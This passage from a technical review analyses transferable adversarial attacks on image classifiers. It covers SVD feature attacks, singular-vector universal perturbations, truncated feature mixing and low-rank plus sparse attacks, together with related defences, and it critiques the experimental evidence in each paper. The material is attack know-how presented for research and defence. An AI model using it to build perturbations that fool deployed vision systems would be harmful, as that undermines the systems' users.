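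Kuvshinova and colleagues conclude that filtering makes the attack harder without stopping it. They add that a network could clip unusually large values at each layer, though the defender would have to estimate the right limits carefully.

A defence can also target the singular value itself during training. Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed adding the term

$$\sum_{i \in I} \|J_i(X)\|_q^q$$

to the training loss, where $X$ is the current batch and $I$ is a set of layers, preferably near the input. Training would then favour weights that make those layers less sensitive to the worst perturbation. They left the test to future work.

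The scale of hidden layers is arbitrary, so a network can lower this penalty by rescaling two layers without changing any predictions, which could undermine the penalty. A penalty on the logits' Jacobian is harder to lower this way, because shrinking the logits makes the model less confident and raises its ordinary training loss.

Roth and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on CIFAR-10, applying it to the largest singular value of the logits' Jacobian at each training image. The resulting networks resisted PGD as well as adversarially trained ones and took as much computation to train. A penalty on each layer's weights, which ignores the images, took less computation but gave little protection. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) applies the idea to universal attacks. It derives upper bounds on their effectiveness from the size of the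 Jacobians and reports that penalising this size made models up to four times as robust while keeping their performance on clean images.

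## Why such directions might carry over to other models

Channels with the same number in two networks, such as channel 40 of Inception-v3 and channel 40 of ResNet-152, usually respond to unrelated patterns, so a channel pattern $u_1$ from one network has no direct counterpart in the other. If an attack built on singular vectors transfers, the networks must have something else in common. It could be the part of the picture they respond to, the visual patterns they detect, or the pixel directions they are sensitive to.

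### Shared content in the leading component

Weng and colleagues argue that the leading component generalises well and marks the object in the picture. For the second claim they cite Eigen-CAM. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, projected the output of a network's last convolutional layer on its leading singular vector. In the notation used here, the result is

$$u_1^{\top} X = s_1 v_1^{\top},$$

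so the heat map is the leading position pattern multiplied by $s_1$. Computing it takes no gradients and no class scores. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin drew a box around the largest bright region and checked it against the true box for the object. The table gives the error rates in percent on ImageNet's validation images.

| Network | Eigen-CAM | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.0 | 65.2 |
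| VGG-16 | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.1 | 55.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.3 | 48.3 |

Eigen-CAM made the fewest errors on four of the five networks, though its lead on DenseNet-121 is negligible. The comparison is inexact because the other methods' scores cover only correctly classified images, while Eigen-CAM's cover all 50,000.

If the leading position pattern tends to fall on the object in every network, it gives an attack a common target. But Eigen-CAM tests only the position pattern, and the SVD feature attack also depends on the channel pattern. Eigen-CAM's heat maps also come from the last convolutional layer, while Weng and colleagues found that their attack transferred better from a middle layer. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.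 For example, in one photograph that VGG-16 labelled "dogsled", Eigen-CAM highlighted a collie, which was only the network's second choice.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also perturbed images with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. In the two examples they show, the Eigen-CAM map hardly changed. They infer that adversarial noise mainly affects the later, fully connected layers. It may also be that an ordinary attack can succeed without disturbing the leading component, so that a different attack could still be designed to disturb it. Weng and colleagues show one photograph where such an attack seems to work. After an attack on Inception-v3 with the SVD branch, the Eigen-CAM maps of ResNet-152 and VGG-16 moved off the object to a trivial region that was the same across models. The maps moved less when the attack was run without the branch. One photograph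 is weak evidence, and Eigen-CAM displays the same component that the attack was designed to disturb.

### What the domain adaptation result covers

The other finding comes from domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of image has to work on another. *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied a training method that makes the features of the two kinds of image hard to tell apart. The method is called adversarial training in that field, but it doesn't involve adversarial examples. The study found that the singular vectors with the largest singular values dominate transfer between the two kinds of image. The features came from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, according to the conference slides *BSP* (Chen, 2019).

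The matrix in that study, which proposes Batch Spectral Penalization, comes from a batch of images, with one feature vector per image. *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning* (2022) later decomposes the same kind of matrix, with one row per image and one column per feature, using features taken just before the classification layer. The leading feature pattern of such a matrix describes what many images have in common, while the leading channel pattern of a single image's feature map describes what many positions in that image share.

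Domain adaptation also involves a different kind of transfer, in which the images change but the model stays the same, whereas a transfer attack uses the same image on a different model. A pattern that survives a switch from product photographs to snapshots inside one ResNet-50 may not exist in an Inception network. The result is a reason to try the leading component in an attack, but it isn't enough to predict that the attack will transfer.

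Even within domain adaptation, a dominant singular value doesn't guarantee good transfer. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for One-stage Object Detector using Offsets to Bounding Box* (2022) compared singular vectors from the two kinds of image, ranked by singular value. Two earlier methods produced features with one singular value much larger than the rest, but their vectors matched less closely between the two than those from the paper's own method. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend penalising the largest singular values, because strengthening them weakens other vectors that the model needs to tell classes apart.

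### The leading component as average activity

The leading component of a feature map $X$ without negative entries tends to resemble the layer's average activity because its position and channel patterns can be chosen to have no negative entries. The leading position pattern is the unit vector $v$ that makes $Xv$ longest, and replacing every negative entry of $v$ with its absolute value can't make $Xv$ shorter. The same argument works for the channel pattern. This is a special case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem.

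Because $s_1 u_1 = X v_1$, each channel's strength in the leading component is a weighted sum of its activations, with more weight at positions where $v_1$ is large. The channel pattern $u_1$ therefore tends to resemble the channels' plain averages. In the earlier two-by-two example, the averages $(3.8, 5.9)$ and $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.997.

This makes it less surprising that the component might carry over. Average activity mostly reflects which patterns appear in the picture and which regions are active, and the active regions could easily be similar across networks. A simple test would be to skip the SVD, multiply the channel averages by the position averages, and send the resulting rank-1 matrix through the second branch. If this worked equally well, the transfer would come from average activity and not from any special property of singular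 vectors. Weng and colleagues don't report such a test.

The theorem applies to Mixed-6e in Inception-v3, where every branch of the block ends in a ReLU. It may not apply to ResNet-152, for which Weng and colleagues used the v2 design. A v2 block adds its result to its input and passes the sum on without a ReLU, so its output can be negative. The next block normalises the sum and applies a ReLU, but Weng and colleagues don't say whether they decomposed the output before or after that ReLU.

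The leading vectors of a raw v2 output can have mixed signs, but they will still roughly align with the average if it is large compared with the variation around it. On undefended models, the SVD branch raised the average success rate by 3.1 points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and by 3.3 points with Inception-v4. If the ResNet-152 figure comes from raw outputs, the attack works without a non-negative feature map.

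### Similarity between representations

Weng and colleagues' own evidence for why the method works uses linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two sets of activations are over the same images. Let $X$ and $Y$ have one row per image, with the mean of each column subtracted. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

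where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, it compares two lists of similarities between pairs of images. If the images that look alike to one layer also look alike to another, the score is high. The layers can have different widths, and reordering or rotating the channels doesn't change the score, so it can compare networks whose channels don't correspond.

They made adversarial versions of 1,000 images on Inception-v3, using S²I-TI-DIM as the base attack, with and without the SVD branch. They first compared clean and adversarial images inside Inception-v3.

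| Layer of Inception-v3 | Without SVD | With SVD |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d_4a | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Mixed_5d | 0.718 | 0.690 |
| Mixed_6e | 0.614 | 0.470 |
| Mixed_7c | 0.277 | 0.212 |
| Final pooling | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| Output | 0.089 | 0.073 |

The branch disturbs the surrogate's features more at every layer. The difference is by far the largest, 0.144, at Mixed_6e, the layer the attack decomposes. An attack that targets a layer should change that layer's features, so this mainly confirms that the branch has an effect. The difference shrinks to 0.015 at the output.

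The second comparison is between networks. Each score measures how similarly Inception-v3 and a target model represent the same 1,000 images.

| Target and layer | Clean images | Adversarial, without SVD | Adversarial, with SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, final pooling | 0.377 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| ResNet-152, output | 0.441 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| VGG-16, final pooling | 0.216 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| VGG-16, output | 0.320 | 0.179 | 0.190 |

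Weng and colleagues conclude that the SVD branch improves transfer by making the two networks' representations of adversarial images more similar, but the change is small. At the output of ResNet-152, the ordinary attack lowers the similarity by 0.223, and the branch restores 0.027 of that loss, or about 12%. For VGG-16, it restores about 7%. All the scores come from one surrogate, one base attack and one set of images, and Weng and colleagues do not estimate how much the scores would vary with other images.

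The higher similarity could also be a result of better transfer instead of its cause. If more adversarial images fool both networks in the same way, the networks' outputs will agree more, and so will the layers just before them. A useful comparison would be an attack that transfers equally well without using singular vectors. If it raised the similarity just as much, the CKA scores would not be evidence about the leading component specifically.

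### The second branch as an extra model

The second branch might help regardless of which component it carries. The full map $X$ and the leading component $Z$ pass through the same layers but give two different functions of the image, so mixing their logits is similar to attacking two surrogate models at once. Dong and colleagues mixed logits in real ensembles by averaging them across several networks. A perturbation that has to fool several models is less likely to rely on errors that only one of them makes, so the second branch could reduce overfitting to the surrogate even if $Z$ contained nothing that other models share.

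Several of Weng and colleagues' results fit this account. Their attack worked best with roughly equal weight on the two branches, and using the leading component alone gave much lower success rates than any mixture. We would expect this if $Z$ behaves like a model that is poor alone but useful when combined with another. They also suggest that the method does worse at the last convolutional layers partly because the leading component there is close to the full map, so mixing the logits adds less, as it would with a second model that nearly copied the first.

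One result counts against the idea that the branch helps only by adding variety to the gradient. S²I-FGSM already averages gradients over 20 altered copies of the image, so the branch should help it less than it helps MI-FGSM. But with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the branch added 6.3 points to S²I-FGSM and only 3.7 to MI-FGSM. This isn't decisive, because the copies vary the image while the branch varies the network, and one kind of variety may not substitute for the other.

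Separating the explanations requires a control that keeps the second branch but sends a random rank-1 matrix through it, or a component with a smaller singular value. If the leading component works because of shared content, these substitutes should do much worse. Weng and colleagues report no such control. They varied the number of components in the branch, but every version included the leading one.

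A random rank-1 matrix with non-negative entries and the same overall size as $Z$ would be a fairer control than the second component. The leading component of a non-negative map has no negative entries, but $v_2$ is perpendicular to $v_1$ and so usually has entries of both signs. The second component would then contain negative activations, which the later layers never receive in normal use, and it might fail for that reason alone.

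Both explanations can be true. The branch may act as a second model, and it may do better than other second models because it keeps the busy regions of the picture.

### Shared edge detectors

The singular vectors of a Jacobian are patterns of pixels, so they can be viewed as images. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that several of theirs closely resemble pictures from feature visualisation research, in which researchers search for the image that most activates a chosen neuron. The resemblance was strongest to pictures for an early edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet, even though none of their vectors came from that network.

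One proposed explanation is that a universal perturbation built from a singular vector disrupts one level of image understanding. For example, if all networks learn to detect edges, whatever their architecture, covering a picture with false edges should confuse all of them. The singular vector method is also mathematically related to feature visualisation, but it increases the response of a whole layer, while feature visualisation follows the gradient of one neuron.

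This would explain why layers near the input, which detect simple patterns, tended to give better perturbations, and why the edge-like vector from VGG-19 transferred best. When Khrulkov and Oseledets added that vector to photographs, many new edges appeared.

But the evidence for the edge-detector explanation is mostly visual resemblance. Khrulkov and Oseledets did not test edge-like patterns made without a network, such as fine stripes of the same strength. If these fooled as many models, the attack would work because networks are generally sensitive to false edges, and the singular vector would be only one way to find such a pattern. The details of the vector would matter too if the patterns made without a network fooled far fewer models.

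Edge detectors also don't explain the SVD feature attack well. The Mixed-6e layer is deep in Inception-v3, and Weng and colleagues got worse results from earlier layers, which they attribute to those layers' lack of semantic information. The two kinds of singular vector seem to work best at different depths, so they may well transfer for different reasons.

### Features packed in similar arrangements

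In a more general theory, transfer depends on how networks store information. A layer with 500 channels can represent far more than 500 features if it gives each feature a direction in activation space and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, because activating one feature partly activates others whose directions aren't perpendicular to it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks exploit this interference and that they transfer when two models have similar arrangements of feature directions.

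They tested the idea on a small artificial task where they could compute everything exactly. The input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network compresses the input to $m$ hidden values, with $m$ smaller than $k$, and computes the class scores from those:

$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h.$$

With seven classes and two hidden values, for example, the network has to fit seven directions into a plane. To move the prediction from class $a$ to class $b$ with the smallest Euclidean change, the attacker should follow

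$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a),$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W_d$ for the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found were very close to this formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing which class had the most evidence. When the hidden layer had as many values as there were classes, so that no packing was necessary, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

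Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. They then took attacks made using one network and tested them on another, with 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

| Training data | Resulting arrangement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | Differs from network to network | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
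| Neighbouring classes active together | Nearly identical | 98% |

Correlated data leaves less freedom in how to arrange the features, so separately trained networks end up with similar arrangements, even if they use different hidden coordinates. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the angles between features are the same in both networks, and so is the best perturbation of the input.

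This has a direct consequence for singular vectors. In the small network, the Jacobian of the hidden layer is $W_e = USV^{\top}$. Rotating the hidden layer by a matrix $Q$ gives

$$QW_e = (QU)\,S\,V^{\top},$$

which has the same singular values and the same right singular vectors. The right vectors are the input perturbations, so a perturbation computed on one network would be equally good on the other. A feature map behaves in the same way. If every position's channels undergo the same rotation, the position pattern $v_1$ is unchanged and only the channel pattern rotates.

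The argument depends on measuring the disturbance by Euclidean length. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the 10-norm ($q = 10$) in most of their tests, and a rotation can change that norm. Rotating $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which still has Euclidean length 1 but a 10-norm of 0.76. Real networks also apply a ReLU to each channel separately, so they can't rotate their features freely.

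Shared geometry doesn't imply that the leading singular vector is the best direction to attack. The best perturbation in the small network depends on the two classes involved, but the singular vectors of $W_e$ are the same for every pair. $W_e$ may also have no single leading singular vector. If the seven class directions have equal length and are evenly spaced around a circle, its two singular values are equal, and the layer is equally sensitive in every direction of the plane. Attacks could still transfer almost perfectly between two such networks, even though neither has a dominant singular direction. Stevinson and colleagues similarly point out that two networks can compress to the same number of dimensions and still need different perturbations, because the angles between the features differ.

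For image classifiers, they trained small vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and measured whether the interference between classes predicted how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two values and 0.16 when it had ten. Even without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

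Networks trained from different starting points also had similar class arrangements, but they shared the same architecture and training data. The main text gives no transfer rates for the image classifiers, so the rise from 5% to 98% applies only to the artificial task. The analysis concerns the final layer, where each class direction can be read from the weights. Extending it to a middle layer, where singular-vector attacks operate, would first require identifying the features there.

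### Low-rank perturbations

If attacks on every model used only a few directions, they might be more likely to coincide. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations do lie in a small subspace. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, with one row per class, and let $y$ be the true class and $k$ its closest rival. If the network is linear near the image, the shortest perturbation that makes the rival catch up is

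$$\delta^{*} = \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad w = J_k - J_y.$$

This is a combination of two rows of $J$. More generally, the gradient of any loss on the logits is a combination of the rows of $J$, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, this space has at most 1,000 dimensions, while the input has 150,528.

The result is less restrictive for the attacks in this literature. MI-FGSM takes the sign of the gradient, which generally moves the step out of that space. $J$ also changes from step to step, so ten steps can use several spaces. The limit comes from the number of classes, so it doesn't apply to attacks on a hidden layer. VGG-19's first pooling layer has more outputs than the image has pixel values, so a change in any input direction could in principle change that layer's output.

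A small subspace helps attacks transfer only if it is aligned with the other model's subspace. If two models each had a 1,000-dimensional subspace, chosen independently at random, a perturbation in one subspace would on average have only 0.7% of its squared length in the other. Low rank would then make transfer harder, because the second model would be insensitive to nearly all of the perturbation. Low rank also doesn't explain why the subspaces would be aligned. Liu and colleagues attribute the alignment to low-level features that models trained on natural images tend to share, which is close to Khrulkov and Oseledets's explanation.

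They also measured rank in a different sense, by applying an SVD to the images' colour channels. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were near zero. Perturbations rebuilt from the top 20% of singular values had a median length of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. These singular vectors describe rows and columns of pixels, not hidden activations or the sensitivity of a layer. For an image 224 pixels wide, the top 20% is about 45 components, so the test does not isolate the first.

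The best evidence for alignment comes from attacks that query the target. Liu and colleagues computed gradients on DenseNet-121 for 9,000 images and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on those gradients. They then restricted an existing query attack, HopSkipJump, to patterns that the autoencoder could produce. The median Euclidean distance needed to fool the target fell from 2.05 to 1.40 on EfficientNet and from 1.63 to 1.07 on ViT. On a ResNet-50 trained from scratch to classify birds, it fell from 1.81 to about 0.75 even when the auxiliary images were photographs of faces. Gradients from one model therefore seem to reveal directions that are useful against quite different models, although the attacker still has to query the target to choose among them.

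Singular vectors did not provide this benefit when Liu and colleagues also built the subspace with principal component analysis (PCA), whose components are the singular vectors of the gradient matrix after subtracting the mean. The attack did about as well as the original one, which used no subspace. They conclude that the useful structure is nonlinear, so a linear subspace misses it. Some of the autoencoder's advantage may also come from its convolutions, which could favour smooth, image-like patterns whatever gradients it learns from.

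The PCA test gives little information about the leading vectors because it kept 9,024 components. A set of 9,000 gradients spans at most 9,000 dimensions, so unless Liu and colleagues took several gradients from each image, they kept the whole span. A more direct test of the singular-vector attacks would keep only the first few components and measure how well they work on other models.

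## Whether the leading component is the right part to use

At Mixed-6e, the SVD feature attack keeps one of 289 singular components for its second branch and drops the rest. Weng and colleagues tested this choice by letting the branch carry the first $k$ components instead:

$$Z = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Moving from the plain base attack to $k=1$ clearly raised the success rate on every target. The rates began to fall once $k$ exceeded 2 and levelled off, with some fluctuation, from about $k=5$. Weng and colleagues plot these results but don't list the numbers. Since the leading component is always included, the test can't show whether the second or third would have worked as well alone.

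Weng and colleagues say the gains level off because $Z$ approaches $X$ as $k$ grows, so the second branch gradually repeats the first. This must happen eventually, because with all 289 components $Z$ equals $X$ and the method reduces to the base attack. It is less clear at $k=5$, where the second branch's features may be close to $X$ but its gradient may not be close to the first branch's. In the singular basis, a branch with $k$ components passes only the first $k$ rows and columns of a change in $X$. At $k=5$ these hold 5,260 of the 221,952 entries, or about 2.4%, compared with 0.5% at $k=1$.

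The decline after $k=2$ could also be numerical. With $k$ components, the stability of the branch's gradient depends on the gap between $s_k$, the last singular value kept, and $s_{k+1}$, the first one dropped. The branch can multiply part of a change by a factor of up to $s_k/(s_k - s_{k+1})$. If the first four singular values are 10, 4, 2.5 and 2.3, this maximum is 1.7 with one component, 2.7 with two and 12.5 with three. Later singular values often lie close together, so the near-tie between $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$ may dominate the gradient of a branch with several components. In that case the third component could hold useful information that the attack fails to exploit.

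### How much weight to give it

The full map's share of the mixed logits is $\beta$. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success rates on all five unseen models rose as $\beta$ increased to about 0.5, then fell. They were much lower at $\beta=0$, where the attack uses only the leading component, than at any other setting.

Weng and colleagues take the fall in attack success rate above $\beta = 0.5$ as a sign that the leading component alone is insufficient. But in their equation a larger $\beta$ gives that component less weight, so the fall shows that the component helps when combined with the full map. The low success rates at $\beta$ near zero show that it isn't enough by itself.

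One likely reason for the failure is that the attack at $\beta=0$ optimises against predictions from rank-1 feature maps rather than full ones. Training never exposed the later layers to rank-1 maps, and they may already give the true class a low score on them. The attack can then keep raising the loss on these predictions while the prediction from the full map stays correct. The target model also classifies from its full features, so it may still classify the adversarial example correctly.

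The attack follows $\beta\, G_X + (1-\beta)\, D(G_Z)$, where $G_X$ comes from the full map and $D(G_Z)$ from the leading component. The best $\beta$ depends on the relative size of the two gradients as well as on how useful each one is, so the peak near 0.5 doesn't mean that the two parts matter equally. If the second gradient were three times as long as the first, it would dominate the sum even at equal weights.

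### Which layer to decompose

Weng and colleagues also compared four layers in each of Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, one from each convolutional block. They found that attacks using Mixed-6e in Inception-v3 and Layer 3 in ResNet-152 transferred best. They attribute the weaker results of the two earlier layers to a lack of semantic information, and those of the last layer to poorer generalisation and a leading component that is already close to the full map.

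This closeness is plausible because the last layer has a small grid. Mixed-7c in Inception-v3 is 8 by 8, so its feature map has at most 64 singular components, compared with 289 for Mixed-6e. With fewer positions to cover, one channel mixture can account for more of the map. If it does, an attack on Mixed-7c should lose much less at $\beta=0$ than an attack on Mixed-6e, which would be easy to check.

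The comparison shows at which layer the leading component is most useful, but FIA uses an earlier layer of Inception-v3, so the best layer may differ between feature-level attacks.

### Removing the leading component from clean features

Weng, Luo and Li, three of the five researchers behind the SVD feature attack, later treated the leading component as the part to discard in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (May 2024). Their targeted attack builds on an earlier method, Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), which randomly mixes features of clean images into those of the adversarial image during the attack. The perturbation has to produce the chosen class despite the mixed-in features, which should make it depend less on the surrogate's exact response.

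Their version, truncated feature mixing (TFM), changes the clean features first:

1. Run a clean image through the surrogate and take its feature map $X$ at a high-level convolutional layer, usually one after two pooling layers.
2. Subtract the leading component, which leaves $X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$.
3. Shuffle these maps within the batch, so that $X'$ may come from a different image.
4. With probability 0.1 at each layer, replace the adversarial image's features $\hat X$ with $\alpha \odot \hat X + (1-\alpha) \odot X'$, where $\alpha$ has a random value between 0 and 0.75 for each channel.

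The clean image never changes, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the decomposition. Nearly equal singular values are therefore much less of a problem here than in the 2023 attack.

Weng, Luo and Li cite Eigen-CAM and RankFeat, a method that removes the leading component to detect images unlike the training data. They take both as evidence that this component contributes most to the surrogate's prediction, and expect removing it to reduce the surrogate's influence on the perturbation.

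The test used 1,000 images and the usual limit of 16, but 300 steps instead of ten. The table gives average targeted success rates in percent, first for CFM and then for TFM. The harder targets are an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and five transformers. The averages include the surrogate wherever it is one of the targets.

| Surrogate | Ten convolutional networks | Six harder targets |
|---|---|---|
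| ResNet-50 | 74.6 → 75.4 | 30.8 → 31.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 78.4 → 80.4 | 58.7 → 60.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.3 → 67.3 | 20.7 → 21.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 39.2 → 40.9 | 8.9 → 12.4 |

All eight averages rose, but most by less than 2 points. Individual results varied more. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success on Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 36.2% to 44.9%, while success on MobileNet-v2 fell from 27.1% to 23.8%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 against two defences, GAL and DVERGE, that train three small networks together so that they don't share weaknesses. Success rose from 54.9% to 61.2% against GAL and from 59.3% to 69.9% against DVERGE.

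The methods in these comparisons also differ in where they mix features. CFM mixes them at the convolutional layers and the final linear layers, while TFM mixes them only at the convolutional layers. Some of the improvement could come from not mixing features at the linear layers.

A second experiment varied how much of the leading component the clean features contained, but it did not include a run with unmodified clean features. The closest substitute is CFM, although it differs in the layers it uses. The table below shows the published success rates, averaged over all sixteen targets. All of these runs used the paper's other contribution, a loss that rescales the logits.

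| Clean features mixed in | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading component doubled | 61.1 | 72.8 | 55.8 |
| Leading component raised by half | 61.8 | 73.9 | 54.9 |
| Unchanged (CFM) | 62.4 | 74.7 | 53.5 |
| Leading component halved | 62.3 | 75.9 | 53.8 |
| Leading component removed | 63.4 | 77.2 | 56.0 |
| First two components removed | 62.8 | 77.2 | 55.3 |

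For the two ResNets, attack success generally rises as the leading component shrinks. Removing the second component as well brings no further gain, which suggests that the benefit comes from reducing the first.

The DenseNet-121 results don't fit this account. Doubling the leading component worked almost as well as removing it, and slightly better on the six harder targets (25.7% against 24.8%). Both versions beat CFM by more than 2 points. Removing the component can't explain that gain if doubling it works nearly as well, so the restriction to convolutional layers probably accounts for much of TFM's advantage on this surrogate.

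With Inception-v3, the average success rate over the ten convolutional networks was 40.9% with the leading component removed, 41.8% with the first two removed, and 36.6% with the leading component halved. The 40.9% may come from a run with the older loss, because eight of the ten success rates in that average are identical to those the paper lists for that loss.

Weng, Luo and Li conclude that the leading component is more strongly tied to the surrogate than the rest of the feature map. The results for three of the four surrogates are consistent with this, but the smaller size of the mixed-in features could also explain them. In the earlier two-by-two example, removing the leading component leaves only 20% of the original squared size, and the remaining entries nearly cancel. TFM therefore mixes in much weaker features than CFM does, and the attack may benefit just because weaker features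 interfere with it less. Shrinking the whole clean map to the same length as the remainder, without changing its pattern, would test this.

### Do the two uses contradict each other?

An attacker could use both procedures in the same run, since one works on the image under attack and the other on clean images. Their explanations are harder to reconcile, because the one from 2023 was that the leading component generalises across models and the one from 2024 was that it depends on the surrogate. If other models shared the component, leaving it in the clean features should make the competition more realistic, since the target model will also detect evidence for the original class, but TFM does better in most cases when the component is removed.

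Both could still hold if models share the component's position pattern but not its effect on the surrogate's logits. An untargeted attack can succeed by disrupting the object's region in any way that changes the prediction, but a targeted attack has to build evidence for one class that other models also recognise, and a strong pattern tied to the surrogate could interfere with that. Neither paper tests this explanation. A direct test would be to replace $Z$ with $X - Z$ in the second branch of the 2023 attack. The attack should then do much worse if the leading component is the part that generalises.

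Liang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, object that earlier feature-mixing methods choose clean features at random instead of optimising them to disrupt the attack. Tuning the features directly might make it less important which singular component the attacker removes beforehand.

### Adding a sparse part

Pu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need*, object that existing SVD-based attacks work at a single layer, follow a single gradient path, and neglect the differences between shallow and deep features. Their method, LRS-Attack, splits a feature map into a low-rank part $L$ and a sparse part $S$, which is zero almost everywhere. $L$ is meant to hold patterns shared across the image, and $S$ local details that help tell classes apart.

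A standard way to find such a split is to solve

$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \|X - L - S\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{rank}(L) \le r, \quad \|S\|_0 \le m.$$

LRS-Attack uses a rescaled and regularised version. A small example shows how the result can differ from the leading component. Take a layer with an activation of 2 everywhere except for one strong response of 8:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 1.0 & 2.7 \\ 1.0 & 1.0 & 2.7 \\ 2.7 & 2.7 & 7.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

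The strong activation skews the leading component towards itself, so the component halves the background in one corner and raises it along the last row and column. With $r=1$ and $m=1$, the low-rank part can instead be 2 everywhere, and the sparse part can have a single nonzero entry of 6. Together they reproduce $X$ exactly and keep the isolated response separate from the background.

The solver alternates between updating $S$ and $L$. With $L$ fixed, it finds $S$ by hard thresholding, which keeps the large entries of $X - L$ and sets the others to zero. With $S$ fixed, it fits $L$ to $X - S$. Pu and colleagues replace the full SVD with a regularised factorisation, which writes $L$ as a product of two thin matrices and updates them in turn. For Mixed-6e with $r=5$, the two matrices would have 5,285 entries in total, compared with 221,952 in the feature map.

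They call the solver warm-started, meaning it starts from an earlier approximation rather than from scratch. This suits an iterative attack because the image changes only slightly at each step, so the previous factors should already be close to the new solution.

LRS-Attack uses sparse parts in shallow layers, both sparse and low-rank parts in middle layers, and low-rank parts in deep layers. Each of these "experts" produces its own logits, and the attack combines them. Using sparse parts in shallow layers fits the 2023 finding that a leading component from those layers transfers poorly. Using low-rank parts in deep layers fits that work less well, because Weng and colleagues also got weaker results from the last convolutional layers. The deep experts could still help if $L$ has more than one component, or if their logits add something to those from other depths.

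Hard thresholding selects entries by magnitude, so it doesn't identify the activations that the classifier uses, but it can recover some of those that the leading component misrepresents. In the two-by-two example, the activation with the largest importance weight was 0.4, and the leading component replaced it with 3.6. The difference of −3.2 has the largest magnitude in the remainder, so thresholding would keep it before any other entry. But the importance weights in that example were invented, and in a real network the largest remaining entry might have no effect on the class.

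Pu and colleagues used Inception-v3, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates, along with the transformers ViT-B, DeiT-B and CaiT-S. This is a much wider range of models than in the 2023 experiments, which used Inception and ResNet models. The abstract of *Low-Rank and Sparsity Are All You Need* claims a consistent improvement over the best existing attacks on convolutional networks, vision transformers and defended models, but gives no success rates.

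LRS-Attack attacks several sets of logits at once, which may help in the same way as attacking several models. A higher success rate for the full method therefore wouldn't by itself show that the sparse part is responsible. A fair test would keep the number of branches and their layers fixed but use a low-rank part in every branch. If the attack then lost most of its advantage, the sparse parts would be contributing something that the leading component lacks.

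### Singular components in defences

A defender instead has to choose which components to suppress. *Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses a module with learned weights to make this choice. The module sets each feature's weight according to the other channels, and is meant to suppress the features that contribute most to the attack. The abstract claims the best black-box robustness so far against various transfer attacks but gives no figures.

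This is only indirect evidence about the leading component of a hidden layer. The abstract describes decomposing the adversarial example itself, whose singular vectors would describe rows and columns of pixels. Learned weights that depend on the other channels can also vary between images, so the defence could work even if the attack is not always in the same singular components.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the perturbation is unlikely to be in the image's leading component. One colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels with an average value of 120 has a largest singular value of at least 26,880. If the perturbation randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 16, its largest singular value would be only about 480, and its size would be spread over all 224 components. It would barely affect the image's leading component but could be larger than the image's content in the smallest ones.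 Real perturbations aren't random, and Liu, Shi and colleagues could rebuild theirs from the top 20% of singular values, but the attack could lie in the rest of those larger components and not in the first.

A defence can also work on the model's features. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) derives which part of the feature covariance's eigenspectrum is most robust for a simplified class of models, then projects the trained model onto that part. The projection adds no computation at test time. The method selects directions by how well they resist attack, so it may exclude a direction with a large singular value.

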